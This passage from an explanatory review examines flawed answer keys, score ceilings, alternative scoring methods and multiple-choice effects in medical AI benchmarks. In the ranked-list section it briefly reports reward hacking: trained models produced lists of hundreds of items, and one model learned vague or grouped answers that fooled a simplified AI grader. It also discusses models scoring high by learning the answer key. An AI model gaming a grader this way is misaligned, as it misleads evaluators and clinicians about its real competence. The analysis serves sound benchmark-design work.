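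Some types of exam question have a more clearly defined best answer than others. When the question is about the most likely diagnosis, the answer depends on probability. If 40% of patients like the one described have disease A, and 20% each have B, C and D, then A is the correct answer, even though this patient probably has something else. Data could in principle settle which disease is most likely. Choosing the "best next step in management" requires the question writer to weigh benefit, risk, cost and delay, and competent doctors may weigh them differently.

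*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab et al., 2024) notes that most MedQA test questions ask for the "best", "most likely" or "most appropriate" option, and calls it "largely unclear" whether only one option fits that description.

### Five ways an item can fail

The simplest fault in an exam question is an incorrect answer key. One MedQA question describes a young woman with heavy periods, easy bruising, a mother who also bruises easily and a prolonged clotting time. The answer is von Willebrand disease, the most common inherited bleeding disorder. If the key listed hemophilia A by mistake, every test-taker who answered correctly would lose the point.

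An answer key can also go out of date. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended starting age for colorectal cancer screening in people at average risk from 50 to 45. A question from 2020 with 50 as the correct answer and 45 as a distractor now marks the recommended age as wrong.

Some questions lack information that the test-taker needs. A question may refer to an X-ray or a table of lab results that was lost when someone copied the text into a dataset. Nananukul and Kejriwal give an example where the missing figure is noted in the question text.

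Other items have two equally defensible options. For example, doctors could reasonably start an otherwise healthy adult with moderate depression on either sertraline or escitalopram. An item that lists both drugs needs another detail, such as a previous reaction to one of them, to make the other the best answer.

Finally, the answer may depend on national guidelines or on what the patient wants. An answer key that says to start colorectal cancer screening at 50 is outdated in the United States but still correct in England, where the national program starts at that age. For many early breast cancers, removing the tumor and giving radiation leads to about the same survival as removing the breast, so a vignette that doesn't mention the patient's wishes gives no basis for choosing between them.

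Exam boards find many of these faults through trials and candidates' results, and drop the affected questions. Anyone who downloads a benchmark gets whatever answer keys its makers collected.

### The physicians' review of MedQA

Saab and colleagues did the first large audit of MedQA's answer keys while testing Med-Gemini, a family of medical models from Google. They recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States and had at least three of them review each of the 1,273 test questions. Reviewers took just over four minutes per question on average.

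The physicians first answered without seeing the key. They could choose more than one option, and they reported whether the question referred to missing information. They then saw the key and could change their answer. Saab and colleagues counted a physician as rejecting the key if the final answer didn't include it, and counted a question as ambiguous if the final answer included more than one option.

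To combine these opinions, they repeatedly drew committees of three from each question's reviewers and averaged the results of 1,000 rounds. When they required a unanimous vote, they found:

| Fault | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one acceptable answer | 0.7% | 9 |

If no question has two faults, these add up to 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions. The physicians ruled out as many as 20.9% of the questions by majority vote.

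The higher figure includes many questions that only one physician objected to, because the same reviewer could be drawn for more than one seat on a committee. If one of three reviewers objected to a question, that reviewer would hold a majority of the seats in 7 of the 27 possible draws. The stricter figure is a better guide to how many questions are clearly faulty, and the higher figure is a better guide to how many are open to dispute.

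Any two physicians' answers overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the key, and by about 75% afterward. Some had probably made a mistake and recognized the right answer in the key, since they were primary care doctors answering questions from many specialties. Others may have deferred to the key, in which case the audit missed some wrong keys. But three doctors working quickly can all be wrong about an unusual disease. The 2.9% could therefore be too low or too high.

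The 0.7% estimate for ambiguous questions is probably too low. The researchers excluded questions with missing information or wrong answer keys. On the remaining questions, the physicians chose an average of 1.065 options before seeing the key and 1.119 afterwards, so some evidently kept their own answer and added the official one. If every final answer contained one or two options, about 12% contained two. Individual physicians accepted two answers much more often than a whole committee agreed that the same question had two.

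### Questions that every model missed

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for faulty answer keys by starting with the models' mistakes. All twelve of their main models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same wrong option. Random mistakes would rarely produce this much agreement, so either the models shared a misconception or the key was faulty.

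Some of the answer keys look doubtful even to a layperson. One PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index, which rates how well people manage daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". In a MedMCQA question about the shape of a molar, typing errors make the options barely readable.

To check the answer keys more systematically, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 612 questions to Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic. These were the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those that every model got right. Claude didn't know which group a question came from or how the models had answered, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then checked all 136 of Claude's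 objections and upheld 125.

| Auditor's verdict | Missed by all twelve (107) | Leading models disagreed (445) | Solved by all twelve (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Outdated key | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Equally defensible alternative | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 24 | 39 | 0 |
| Total with a fault | 65 | 60 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 suspect questions had a wrong or outdated key. In the other 100, the auditor objected that the question was flawed or that another option was just as good. Correcting the keys would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

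No clinician checked the audit's verdicts, and an AI auditor may share misconceptions with the models whose answers made the questions look suspicious. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the flagged questions as needing review rather than as confirmed errors. The audit also concentrated on questions that at least one leading model missed, so it can't show how common faulty answer keys are overall. It found no faults in 60 questions that every model solved, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% in that group.

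Only 12 of the 107 questions came from MedQA, so at least one model gave the keyed answer on every other MedQA question. If the physicians were right that about 37 keys are wrong, at least one model gave the same wrong answer as the key on at least 25 of those questions.

Using a capable model as the grader can also complicate scoring, because its answer may differ from the key. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade free-text answers against reference answers in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 open medical benchmarks. They found that some new models can correct poor references, which they call an "unanticipated benefit and issue". This helps when the grader is right, but it makes the score depend on the grader's medical judgments as well as on the reference answer.

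### When clinicians take on the hardest questions

Clinicians disagree with MedQA's answer key much more often on questions that a model has missed. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 questions from the five-option version: 255 that a version of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key and 64 that it had answered correctly. Two clinicians answered each question and could search the internet. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, far longer than the physicians in Saab and colleagues' study did.

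One clinician, a medical resident who had passed a British postgraduate exam, answered all 319 questions and agreed with the answer key on 52.0% of them. Nine other clinicians split the same questions, and their individual rates of agreement with the key ranged from 50.7% to 58.8%. On 97 questions (30%), neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the key's answer.

Recchia and colleagues can't tell whether those 97 questions were too hard, had faulty answer keys or reflected differences between British and American practice. Most of the nine clinicians worked in the United Kingdom. One of the nine had passed all the USMLE exams and agreed with the key on 57.1% of 35 questions, about the same as the others. This is weak evidence that national differences were not the main cause.

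The clinicians could also read GPT-4's explanation of its answer, which may have persuaded them. The published percentages imply that the resident sided with GPT-4 against the key on at least 137 of the 255 questions where the two conflicted. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. After this warning, the resident's agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%, but the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed.

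Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose most of their questions from those that a good model misses, where faulty keys are concentrated, so their results do not mean that 30% of all MedQA keys are doubtful. The study does suggest that a model's mistakes on MedQA need checking before anyone treats them as gaps in medical knowledge.

### The highest score that medical knowledge can earn

Imagine a benchmark in which 5% of the keys are wrong and another 3% of the items have two equally good options, one of which is the key. A perfect clinician, who always knows the best answer but has never seen the keys, would earn:

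| Type of item | Share of test | Chance of matching the key | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 92% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Two equally good options | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Wrong key | 5% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 93.5% |

More generally, if a share *w* of the keys are wrong and a share *t* of the items have two equally good options:

highest expected score = 1 − *w* − *t*/2

Luck makes little difference to the clinician's score. On a test as long as MedQA's, the clinician would have to guess on about 38 items, and the score would typically vary by about three questions, or a quarter of a percentage point. Even if every guess were right, the clinician would score only 95%.

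Those percentages are only for illustration, but Saab and colleagues' strict figures allow a rough estimate of the highest expected score on MedQA. Wrong answer keys would lower a perfect clinician's expected score by 2.9 percentage points, and ambiguous questions would lower it by about 0.35. The highest expected score is then about 96.8% if the clinician can always work out the answer without the missing information, and about 93.9% if they have to guess blindly among four options whenever information is missing.

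The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored 94.66%, which is within that range. MedQA may therefore be unable to show that a model knows more medicine than these do.

Results from Germany also suggest that flaws in MedQA's questions are part of the reason scores stop there. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 98% on the official German exams, from which the exam institute had already removed invalid questions. The comparison is loose because the exams and models differ. But a model could hardly score that high if 5% of the answers in the German key were wrong, unless it had learned the key.

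The same limit applies to people. Nananukul and Kejriwal compare the models with an expert score of 87% on MedQA, and the experts may have lost some of the other 13 points because of flaws in the questions.

### What a score above the limit would mean

If a model scored 98% on a benchmark where a perfect clinician could expect 93.5%, the first thing to check would be the estimate of faulty items, because the reviewers may have rejected correct answers. If the estimate is right, the model must be choosing some keyed answers that medical knowledge alone would not lead it to choose.

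A model could choose the keyed answer even when it isn't clearly the best one, because the model saw the questions and their answer keys in training. It could also have learned the question writers' habits. For example, a model trained on MedQA's training questions could learn which of two reasonable treatments the writers usually prefer. Or it could have learned the same outdated advice as the writer from older medical texts, in which case learning the current guideline could lower its score.

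Med-Gemini's results show that a model can match the answer key on most questions that physicians consider flawed. It scored 91.1% on the full MedQA test and 91.8% after Saab and colleagues removed the questions that physicians unanimously judged to have missing information or a wrong key. The small rise implies that Med-Gemini had matched the key on roughly four-fifths of the removed questions. It missed these questions about twice as often as the others, but blind guessing would have matched only a quarter of the keys. Perhaps many of the keys were right, or the missing information was not essential. The model may also have learned what the question writers expected, since its training included MedQA's training questions.

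A model that predicts the answer key well can outscore a clinician with better medical knowledge. Suppose it correctly answers 98% of the sound items in the example above and matches the key on 80% of the faulty ones. Its score is 0.92 × 98% + 0.08 × 80%, or 96.6%. That is three points higher than the perfect clinician's score, even though the model misses 2% of the sound items.

### Why rankings can survive faulty keys

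Faulty keys lower a score without necessarily changing who comes first. If every model misses an item because its key is wrong, they all lose the same point. When a share *f* of the items are faulty, the reported gap between two models is:

reported gap = (1 − *f*) × gap on sound items + *f* × gap on faulty items

If 8% of the items are faulty and one model leads another by 5 points on the sound ones, the second model would have to lead by more than 57 points on the faulty ones to score higher overall, which is unlikely. If the first model's lead on the sound items is only half a point, a 6-point lead on the faulty ones would be enough.

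In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, removing all 125 suspect questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order of the twelve models unchanged, except that it separated a tied pair. DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash had both scored 86.83% across the four benchmarks. Without the suspect questions, Flash led by 89.87% to 89.56%. These figures imply that Pro had matched the answer key on 28 of the suspect questions and Flash on 19. The two models had tied because Flash answered nine more of the remaining questions correctly, which offset Pro's nine extra matches.

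The stable order is only partly reassuring. Every model had missed the same 65 of the 125 questions, so only removing some of the other 60 could have changed the ranking. Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite research on ten widely used machine-learning test sets, which found that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average and that a few percent more errors could reverse which of two models ranked higher.

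Faulty answer keys would distort a ranking most if only some of the models had learned to predict them. In the example with 8% faulty items, a model that matches 80% of the faulty keys scores almost 5 points higher than one that relies on medical knowledge alone. That difference is far larger than the gaps between the top four models on MedQA.

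## How can answers be scored when several are defensible?

Test makers can accept more than one answer, ask for a ranked list, give credit in proportion to an expert panel's votes, or grade free text against a list of criteria. All four methods can give credit for a reasonable answer that a single key would mark wrong. They cost more than a single key, and some let a model raise its score just by writing more. Physicians often disagree about the grading, and researchers can only partly explain why.

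### One question, five scores

Consider again the adult with moderate depression for whom sertraline and escitalopram are equally reasonable. Suppose a question asks which drug to start and also offers mirtazapine and diazepam. The key is sertraline, but the model prefers escitalopram. Its score depends on the method:

| Scoring method | What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | Escitalopram | 0 |
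| Accepted answers | Escitalopram | 1 |
| Ranked list, with sertraline as the only correct answer | Escitalopram, then sertraline | 0.5 |
| Expert panel | Escitalopram | 0.5 |
| Rubric | A paragraph recommending escitalopram | 0.6 |

The last two scores depend on the panel's votes and the rubric's criteria, which are set out below.

### A set of accepted answers

The simplest change is to replace the key with a set of acceptable options:

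score = 1 if the answer is in the set, 0 if it is not

If the set of accepted answers contains sertraline and escitalopram, either drug earns the full point. A computer can still mark the answers, but someone has to decide which options belong in the set, and the physicians who rechecked MedQA often disagreed about that.

Accepting a second answer also raises the score a test-taker can get by blind guessing. On a question with four options, a guess would be right half the time instead of a quarter. The effect on a whole test is small if few questions have a second answer. If one question in ten did, the average score from guessing would rise from 25% to 27.5%.

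An accepted-answer set treats its members as equally good, even when specialists slightly prefer one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a more refined method, based on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale of appropriateness. A model is not penalized for choosing either of two equivalent antibiotics. If one is better, the penalty for choosing the other is the difference between their harm ratings. Actions of doubtful benefit go into an "uncertain" category, and recommending many of them lowers a separate score for restraint.

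The three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. A three-point range is a lenient definition of agreement, and the figure excludes the uncertain actions, where disagreement is most likely. The method also takes a lot of work, as the physicians made 12,747 ratings, or about 127 per case.

### Ranked lists

A model can also list several answers in order of preference. A common way to score the list is:

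score = 1 / position of the first correct answer

A ranked list of answers can be scored as 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, or 0 if no answer is correct. If sertraline is the only correct answer, the list "escitalopram, sertraline" scores 1/2, and "mirtazapine, escitalopram, sertraline" scores 1/3. If escitalopram is also acceptable, the two lists score 1 and 1/2. The average score over all questions is called the mean reciprocal rank.

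Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single Answer Is Not Enough* that lists of answers suit medicine because doctors usually consider several possibilities before settling on one. They turned four multiple-choice benchmarks into open-ended questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the answer key 49% of the time when it had to give a single answer. When it could give a list, 68% of its lists included the keyed answer, usually at or near the top. They conclude that models often have the knowledge to answer correctly but fail to select the right answer. That may be true, but the lists averaged 3.4 items, and giving more answers raises the chance of including the keyed one.

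They also tested how much accepting only one answer per question affects scores on MedQA. They re-marked the answer lists from one of their own models, using the answers that physicians had approved when relabelling the benchmark. Of 1,149 lists, 233 contained the official answer. Another 43 had been marked wrong but contained an answer that physicians had approved. Accepting those answers would raise the model's score from 20.3% to 24.0%.

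The true effect could be larger or smaller. The marking program searched for matching text, so it would have missed both approved and official answers that were worded differently. Some of the 43 lists may have contained an official answer that it missed.

The set of approved answers also seems broad. Of the 233 lists with the official answer, 133 contained every approved answer, and 55 of those 133 were for questions with more than one approved answer. If the other 78 questions had only one, then 155 of the 233 questions, or two-thirds, had several. The physicians as a group agreed on several answers for far fewer questions, so the set probably includes options that only one physician chose.

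Lists are also easy to exploit, because extra items after the first correct one don't lower the score. Most models in the study gave two to five items, but Google's MedGemma 4B averaged 95. Four models averaged more than 700 after Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained them with rewards for including the right answer or placing it early. Lists that long don't help a doctor, though much of the length may have been repetition by models that failed to stop, rather than a strategy.

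The reciprocal formula limits the benefit of listing many answers, since a correct answer in 50th place earns only 0.02. A rule that gives full credit for a correct answer anywhere in the list has no such limit. Developers can cap the number of items or subtract points for length, but models may learn other ways to exploit the scoring. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues used an AI grader with simplified instructions during training, their model learned to give vague or grouped answers, which earned high rewards but scored poorly in the final evaluation.

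### Votes from an expert panel

A ranked list doesn't show whether the first choice is far better than the second or only slightly better. Votes from an expert panel give some indication. Each option earns:

credit = votes for the option / votes for the most popular option

Suppose ten clinicians answer the depression question. Six choose sertraline, three escitalopram and one mirtazapine. The credits are:

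| Option | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Escitalopram | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Mirtazapine | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Diazepam | 0 | 0/6 = 0 |

Medical educators developed script concordance tests to assess judgment under uncertainty. Each item describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment and then adds new information. For example, a woman becomes short of breath two weeks after knee surgery, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, then learns that one of her calves is swollen. The test-taker rates how this finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 meaning no change. The credit for each rating depends on a panel's votes. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* explains the formula.

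A perfect score on such a test requires choosing the panel's most popular answer on every item, which the panel members don't do. With a 6–3–1 split, a randomly chosen member would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. A test-taker who chose answers in the same proportions as the panel would therefore score about 77% on items like this one.

Small panels also make the credits unreliable. If clinicians in general were evenly divided between sertraline and escitalopram, a panel of nine would still split 6–3 or more unevenly about half the time. Another panel could easily give escitalopram the full point. Scores can also depend on how experienced the panel is, as Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020) found with 985 medical students and 75 experts in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to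 writing these tests, notes that the best scoring method is still debated.

### Language models on script concordance tests

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* the largest test of language models on such questions. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they gave ten models 750 questions from ten datasets and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

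These scores are all much lower than the same models' usual results on multiple-choice exams. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method. Even a good doctor loses points whenever the panel is divided, so o3's score of 67.8% doesn't mean it got a third of the questions wrong. The comparison with doctors is more informative, since they faced the same scoring rule.

*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely chose 0, treating new information as decisive when the experts thought it changed little or nothing. McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, and PcMED Project's summary suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored below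 GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, but o3, also a reasoning model, came first. Newer models may do better.

### HealthBench and grading by rubric

The first three methods work best with short answers. For longer ones, graders can use a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and a language model grades the answers. Most of the criteria are specific to one conversation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation.

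Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score for a response is:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Results below 0 count as 0. An invented rubric for the depression question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the response meet it? |
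|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable first antidepressant, such as sertraline or escitalopram | +8 | Yes |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | +6 | No |
| Explains that the drug may take several weeks to work | +4 | Yes |
| Arranges a follow-up appointment | +2 | No |
| Recommends starting two antidepressants together | −8 | No |

The response earns 12 of 20 possible points, or 0.6. It would earn the same score if it recommended sertraline. If it recommended both drugs at once, it would lose 8 points and score 0.2.

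Negative points can cancel all the credit a response earns. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, describe the assistant's response about a patient with hemophilia who is bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for emergency help, takes away 10 for failing to do so, and offers 15 for other advice. The assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but lost 10 because it never said to call for help. Its total was −3 out of 25, so it scored 0. Without the penalty it would have scored 0.28.

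Rubrics without penalties have the same weakness as long lists. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post, criticizes a study in *Science* in which AI scored 89% on patient management and doctors scored 34%. The rubric had 22 items and deducted no points for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a model that listed everything could outscore a doctor who gave a short, sensible plan.

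Adding up points can also hide a serious omission. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo describe a small study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Zheng, Li and colleagues try to prevent minor points from making up for major gaps by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of a case's 30 criteria. Above that threshold,

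score = (criteria met − 9) / 21

A response that meets 15 criteria scores 29% instead of 50%, and one that meets 9 scores 0 instead of 30%. But all the criteria count equally, so a response can still pass the threshold without meeting the most important one.

They chose the threshold by asking physicians to write answers to 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the criteria on average. The 11 language models met 40% to 52%. An AI model graded the language models' answers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a low score can reflect a very demanding rubric as well as a poor answer.

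### Why do physicians disagree about the grading?

For part of HealthBench, OpenAI had at least two physicians judge whether the same response met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 response-criterion pairs.

The physicians disagreed only about a third less often than chance would produce. They judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, and two graders who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

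Most of the variation in the judgments (81.8%) depended on the particular combination of physician, response and criterion, or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians for only 2.4%. Replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient graders would therefore change little. The medical specialty involved didn't explain much of the variation either.

Missing information was one of the few factors with a clear effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

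| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or unclear as when there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians who don't know the best treatment can still agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. When a conversation leaves out the patient's age or other drugs, each physician may fill the gap differently.

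These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer conversations would reduce disagreement but leave most of it. In 94% of cases there were only two graders, so a split between them doesn't show who was right.

Physicians also disagree in other rubric-based tests. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts graded 108 responses about cancer patients. Pairs of experts agreed on 69% to 78% of ratings, depending on the aspect of the response, and experts agreed with an AI grader about as often. HealthBench's developers reported a similar result for their own AI grader. An AI grader may therefore be about as good as another physician, but this is a modest standard given how often physicians disagree. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend correcting agreement figures for chance, because uncorrected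 figures can make graders look much more reliable than they are.

### When does disagreement reflect real uncertainty?

A panel's votes don't show whether a minority answer is a reasonable view or a mistake. If the clinician who chose mirtazapine had misread the question, that option would still earn 0.17. The majority can also be wrong, for example if most of the panel learned a treatment that is now outdated. *Pain Management in Older Adults* acknowledges that the scores on its own script concordance test measure agreement with pooled expert opinion and aren't checked against any external standard.

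Test makers can look for the cause of a split in several ways:

- They can add details that the question left out. If the clinicians then agree, the original question was incomplete.
- They can ask the same clinicians again some weeks later. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement was inconsistency. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia (abnormal-looking cells) only 53% of the time.
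- They can ask the panel which questions are confusing. The urologists on the panel for *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* did this, and the researchers dropped 18 questions.
- They can check the answers against clinical guidelines.

Comparing scoring criteria with clinical guidelines can expose some errors. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without formally linking them to medical evidence. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports a check of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in which an AI system compared the criteria with guidelines and researchers verified the results by hand. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline. Another 28, about 3%, contradicted one and so may have penalized models for following official advice. For 67 the guideline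 contained nothing relevant, and for 9 it reported that evidence was lacking or experts disagreed.

A split vote among clinicians is most likely to reflect real uncertainty if they have all the relevant facts, still disagree after hearing one another's reasons, and can each cite a guideline that allows their choice. Even then, the votes don't measure how good the treatments are. A 6–3 vote for sertraline over escitalopram doesn't mean that sertraline works twice as well. If the two are equally good, an accepted-answer set that gives full credit for either is fairer than giving escitalopram half a point.

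### One key or several?

A single answer key takes little work to use, and anyone who applies it to the same answers will get the same score. It also leaves little room to dispute an individual result, which matters when a company wants to advertise one. A rubric score depends on the grader, and a panel score depends on who sat on the panel. For questions on which experts independently agree, the extra work of using a rubric or panel would gain nothing.

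The case for accepting several answers is strongest when models have similar scores. On MedQA, accepting the physicians' alternatives raised one model's score by 3.7 percentage points, while less than one point separates the top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. Those four would probably gain less, because they already match the answer key on about 95% of questions. But they might not all gain equally, so their ranking could change.

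Benchmark developers can combine scoring methods. They could keep a single key for most questions, rewrite those that lack information, and accept two answers where experts who know all the facts consider both equally good. They could reserve rubrics for tasks with no short answer, such as advising a patient. Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest reporting results separately for cases on which physicians agreed and disagreed. Readers could then see whether a model's answer was clearly wrong or was one that a minority of physicians also gave.

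## How much does the multiple-choice format change the result?

AI models score far higher on medical questions when the questions include answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop comes from how they ran and graded the test, so the drop overstates how much the models depend on the options. Models also lose points when researchers replace the correct option with "none of the above", although reasoning models lose fewer. Memorization seems to explain little of the models' scores. In some tests, however, forcing a model to choose an option makes it look worse than the advice it gives.

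### How the options help

A test-taker who doesn't know the answer can guess and improve the odds by ruling out some options. Someone who has forgotten how to treat gout may still notice that two of the four drugs listed are antibiotics, which leaves an even chance between the other two.

Answer options also let a model recognize the answer instead of recalling it. A model may fail to name von Willebrand disease from a description of a patient, yet pick it out after checking each option against the case. The options show how specific the answer has to be, for example whether "pneumonia" is enough or the model must name the bacterium.

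If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions unaided and guesses among *m* remaining options on the rest, its expected score is:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

With *k* at 50.9%, guessing among all four options on the remaining questions would give a score of 63%, and guessing between two would give 75%. The models averaged 82.3%, which means that they chose the correct answer on at least 64% of the questions they had failed without options. The options evidently helped them more than narrowing the choice to two and guessing would have.

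Some of the help that models get from the answer options doesn't depend on the patient's case. When Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed models the options without the question in *ReMedQA*, the models typically still chose the correct answer 40% to 50% of the time, and some exceeded 50%.

### What happens when the options are hidden

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the models the same 2,576 questions from three benchmarks with and without answer options. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each free-text answer meant the same as the answer key.

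| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| All three | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Every model lost at least 23 points when the answer options were hidden. Hiding them also revealed differences between models that the standard test did not. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7% on MedQA, but without options they scored 76.5% and 70.2%, and the difference between those two scores is too large to attribute to chance.

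Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options. They are probably right, but at least three other things could have lowered the scores.

First, some questions make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a molar, and nobody could tell which statement the examiner meant without seeing the list. MedMCQA had the largest drop, which fits this explanation. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tried to select only questions that could stand alone before removing the options. Even so, the medical experts who checked a sample of 1,200 answers set aside 167 because the question was unclear or invalid.

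Second, the grader compared each answer with a single key, so a model that can't see the options may name a better treatment than any of them and get no credit. An independent expert, a veterinarian, agreed with the grader on 49 of 50 answers but also saw the key, so this mainly shows that the grader compared answers with the key correctly. The effect may be modest, since one model gained 3.7 points when Taveekitworachai and colleagues accepted physicians' alternative answers on MedQA. But those alternatives all came from the original options, so good answers that weren't among them still earned no credit.

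Third, most models wrote much less when they had no options to discuss. The three models that lost the most points were MedGemma 4B (40.0), MedGemma 27B (37.6) and Qwen 3.5 9B (36.8). The published usage figures, which count prompt and reply together, show that text per question also shrank the most for these three. It fell by about 90%, compared with 25% to 77% for the other nine. The comparison is rough because the figures with options also include PubMedQA's long prompts. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models such as MedGemma rely more on the options, but the shorter replies could also explain why these models lost more points.

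The 31 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much the options help than to a measurement of it. It is also unclear how doctors would compare, since none took the same questions without options.

### Replacing the correct option

Researchers can also keep the multiple-choice format and change the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in *JAMA Network Open*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 in both versions:

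| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest points. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

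Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning through a case should do equally well on both versions, and that a drop suggests it matches familiar patterns. The results do show a weakness, because a model that picks a wrong treatment when the right one is missing could do harm. But the models may also have picked wrong options because nearly all the exam questions they were trained on would have had a proper answer among the options. "None" was also correct on all 68 altered questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. A better test would mix in questions where "none" is wrong.

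The 32 questions that failed the clinician's check suggest that the second-best option may be a reasonable choice once the best one is replaced. Studies that make this substitution automatically may therefore mark some defensible answers as wrong.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, ran a wider set of tests on eight models. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, and the others included QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and several smaller models. They used only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so any change could only lower the score. The changes were:

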